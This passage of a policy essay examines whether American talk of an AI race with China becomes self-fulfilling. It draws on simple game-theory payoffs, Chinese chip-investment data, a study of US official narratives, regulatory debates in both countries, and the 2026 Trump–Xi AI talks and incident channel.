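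If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5 − 3p, which is more than the 4 − 4p from holding back, whatever the value of *p*. Both countries race even if each is certain that the other would have held back, so neither hostile nor friendly talk changes the outcome. The dispute between hawks and their critics therefore depends on how much a lead is worth. The second game fits the view that recursive self-improvement will make a short lead permanent, while the first fits the view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did.

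The two governments may also be playing different games. Beijing's plans treat AI more like electricity than a prize, so suppose its payoff for racing alone is 3. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who takes this literally will conclude that the American payoff for racing alone is 5 and that the United States is certain to race. China's best reply is then to race as well, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0, although it would have preferred that both hold back. Claims about the value of a lead could therefore do more damage than hostile language, because Washington could no longer make a believable promise of restraint.

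Fear of a shared disaster, by contrast, encourages restraint. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. Suppose that a lead is worth 5, but that a race by either country creates a danger with an average loss of 1.5 for each of them. Racing alone is then worth 3.5, racing together 0.5, and holding back alone −1.5. Holding back is the better choice when *p* is below 20 percent. A government can value a lead highly and still prefer restraint, but it needs to be fairly confident that its rival will hold back too.

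Real governments can partly observe each other and change their choices in response, which gives them more room to agree than the second game suggests.

### China's chips before and after 2022

The Chinese chip industry is the best place to look for an American effect, because official support for it began years before the October 2022 rule. In 2014 Beijing published a national plan for the industry and set up an investment fund of about 139 billion yuan. A second fund of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The competition frame can't have caused the first fund, which was set up three years before the frame took hold in Washington.

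The later funds look more like a reaction to US restrictions. The second was 47 percent larger than the first and opened months after the United States blacklisted Huawei. The third was 69 percent larger than the second and came after the 2022 rule. But a government pleased with its programme might have increased the money anyway, and inflation accounts for a little of the growth.

Purchases of chipmaking equipment give a similar result. According to the industry association SEMI, sales to China rose from about $13 billion in 2019 to $30 billion in 2021, before the rule, and then from $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024. Some of the later buying was itself a response to the controls, as factories that feared losing access stockpiled equipment. The figures also include purchases by foreign-owned factories in China.

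The controls probably changed private companies' behaviour more than the government's aims. Chinese firms had often preferred foreign chips to the domestic ones Beijing wanted them to buy, and the risk of being cut off gave them their own reason to switch. By November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent was describing "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 as China built its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. The controls seem to have strengthened the drive for self-reliance, but hawks are right that this drive already existed.

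There is much less evidence of a self-fulfilling race to AGI. China's 2017 AI plan came out five months before the American strategy that announced great-power competition. That year, two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the shock had come from AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a Go champion in 2016. They were describing a reaction to American technology, at a time when American officials had not yet said much about an AI race.

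Beijing has also not pooled the country's compute for a crash programme since then. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This supports their view that there is still time to avoid a race, but it is also evidence against the idea that race talk alone is enough to start one, since Americans have been talking this way for nine years. A shortage of chips may have held China back, in which case the controls have so far delayed the race they were expected to provoke.

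### How Washington changed its story

In *Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"*, Bode, Ducci and Lee (2025) reject the idea that American policy hardened simply because China grew stronger. They analysed official American statements on technology and China from January 2009 to March 2024 and identified recurring plots, such as vulnerable supply chains and a contest between democracies and autocracies.

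At the start of the period, officials mostly told a liberal story in which trade makes countries depend on each other, which makes war less likely. From Obama's second term, they increasingly described the same dependence as a danger, and China as an adversary that wanted to change the international order rather than a potential partner. Bode and colleagues find no master plan behind the change; many officials, analysts and academics repeated and extended the new story until restrictions seemed like common sense and alternatives became hard to propose.

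The gradual change is good evidence against the idea that a few hawks or companies designed the policy. It is weaker evidence that stories drove the policy, because during those years China also built military bases on disputed reefs, hacked American companies and announced plans to replace foreign technology. Officials could have changed their story in response. The study also covers only American statements, so it bears on how Washington came to impose controls but not on how Beijing reacted to them.

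One of Bode and colleagues' own examples suggests that a story of rivalry leads to a military build-up only when other circumstances favor it. They point out that Americans described Japan and Germany as technological rivals in the 1980s, in much the same terms of national decline. Washington put tariffs on Japanese electronics and negotiated an agreement on chips, but the United States and Japan did not arm against each other, because Japan was an ally that relied on American protection.

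### Safety rules in the two countries

American talk of a race could also affect debates inside China. A Chinese official who wants compulsory safety tests has to persuade colleagues that the United States won't use the delay to pull further ahead, and American promises to win make that harder. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between the two countries were damaging joint efforts to manage AI's risks. Chinese experts are well placed to know how such debates go in Beijing, but they also have a diplomatic reason to blame Washington.

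China's record on regulation is mixed. The Chinese cabinet included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The omission could mean that supporters of strict rules had lost ground, but a slowing economy would also explain it. In September 2025, Chinese authorities issued a new version of their AI safety framework, which covers the risk that people lose control of AI. American talk of a race evidently hasn't silenced the people in China who worry about safety.

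In the United States, the frame's use against regulation is much better documented. Companies have cited China in campaigns against state and federal rules, and the government now makes the same argument. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. When Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on a speech by Bessent.

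Appeals to competition with China don't always persuade lawmakers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the moratorium's supporters had said the country needed it to beat China. Senators cared more about child safety and states' rights. California passed a safety law for advanced models two months later.

These domestic fights matter abroad because the Chinese government can't easily tell why Washington has dropped a rule. The reason may be lobbying that had little to do with China, but from outside, dropping the rule looks the same as a decision to race.

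### What the talks of 2026 produced

Defenders of the frame reply that rivals can compete and still make agreements, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. The 2026 talks between the United States and China give this reply some support.

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, reports China's account that he told Trump the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

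Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the visit ended with an agreement to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits, the next in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced that the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua's report of the same day still used "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications but found no major breakthrough.

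On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

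The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. The new agreement's scope is unclear, because Bessent spoke in the same interview of "any military decisions" and of "major military actions". Even an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds would count as involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

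Bessent insisted that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and the two governments kept the subjects separate. The American rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The new controls didn't stop the talks, which counts against the strongest form of the self-fulfilling argument. But neither government has agreed to anything that would slow its AI development or weaken its position against the other, so the talks don't show that either would hold back in the game's sense.

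The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have taken the accident for a deliberate American attack. A prompt warning would help only if Chinese officials received and believed it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
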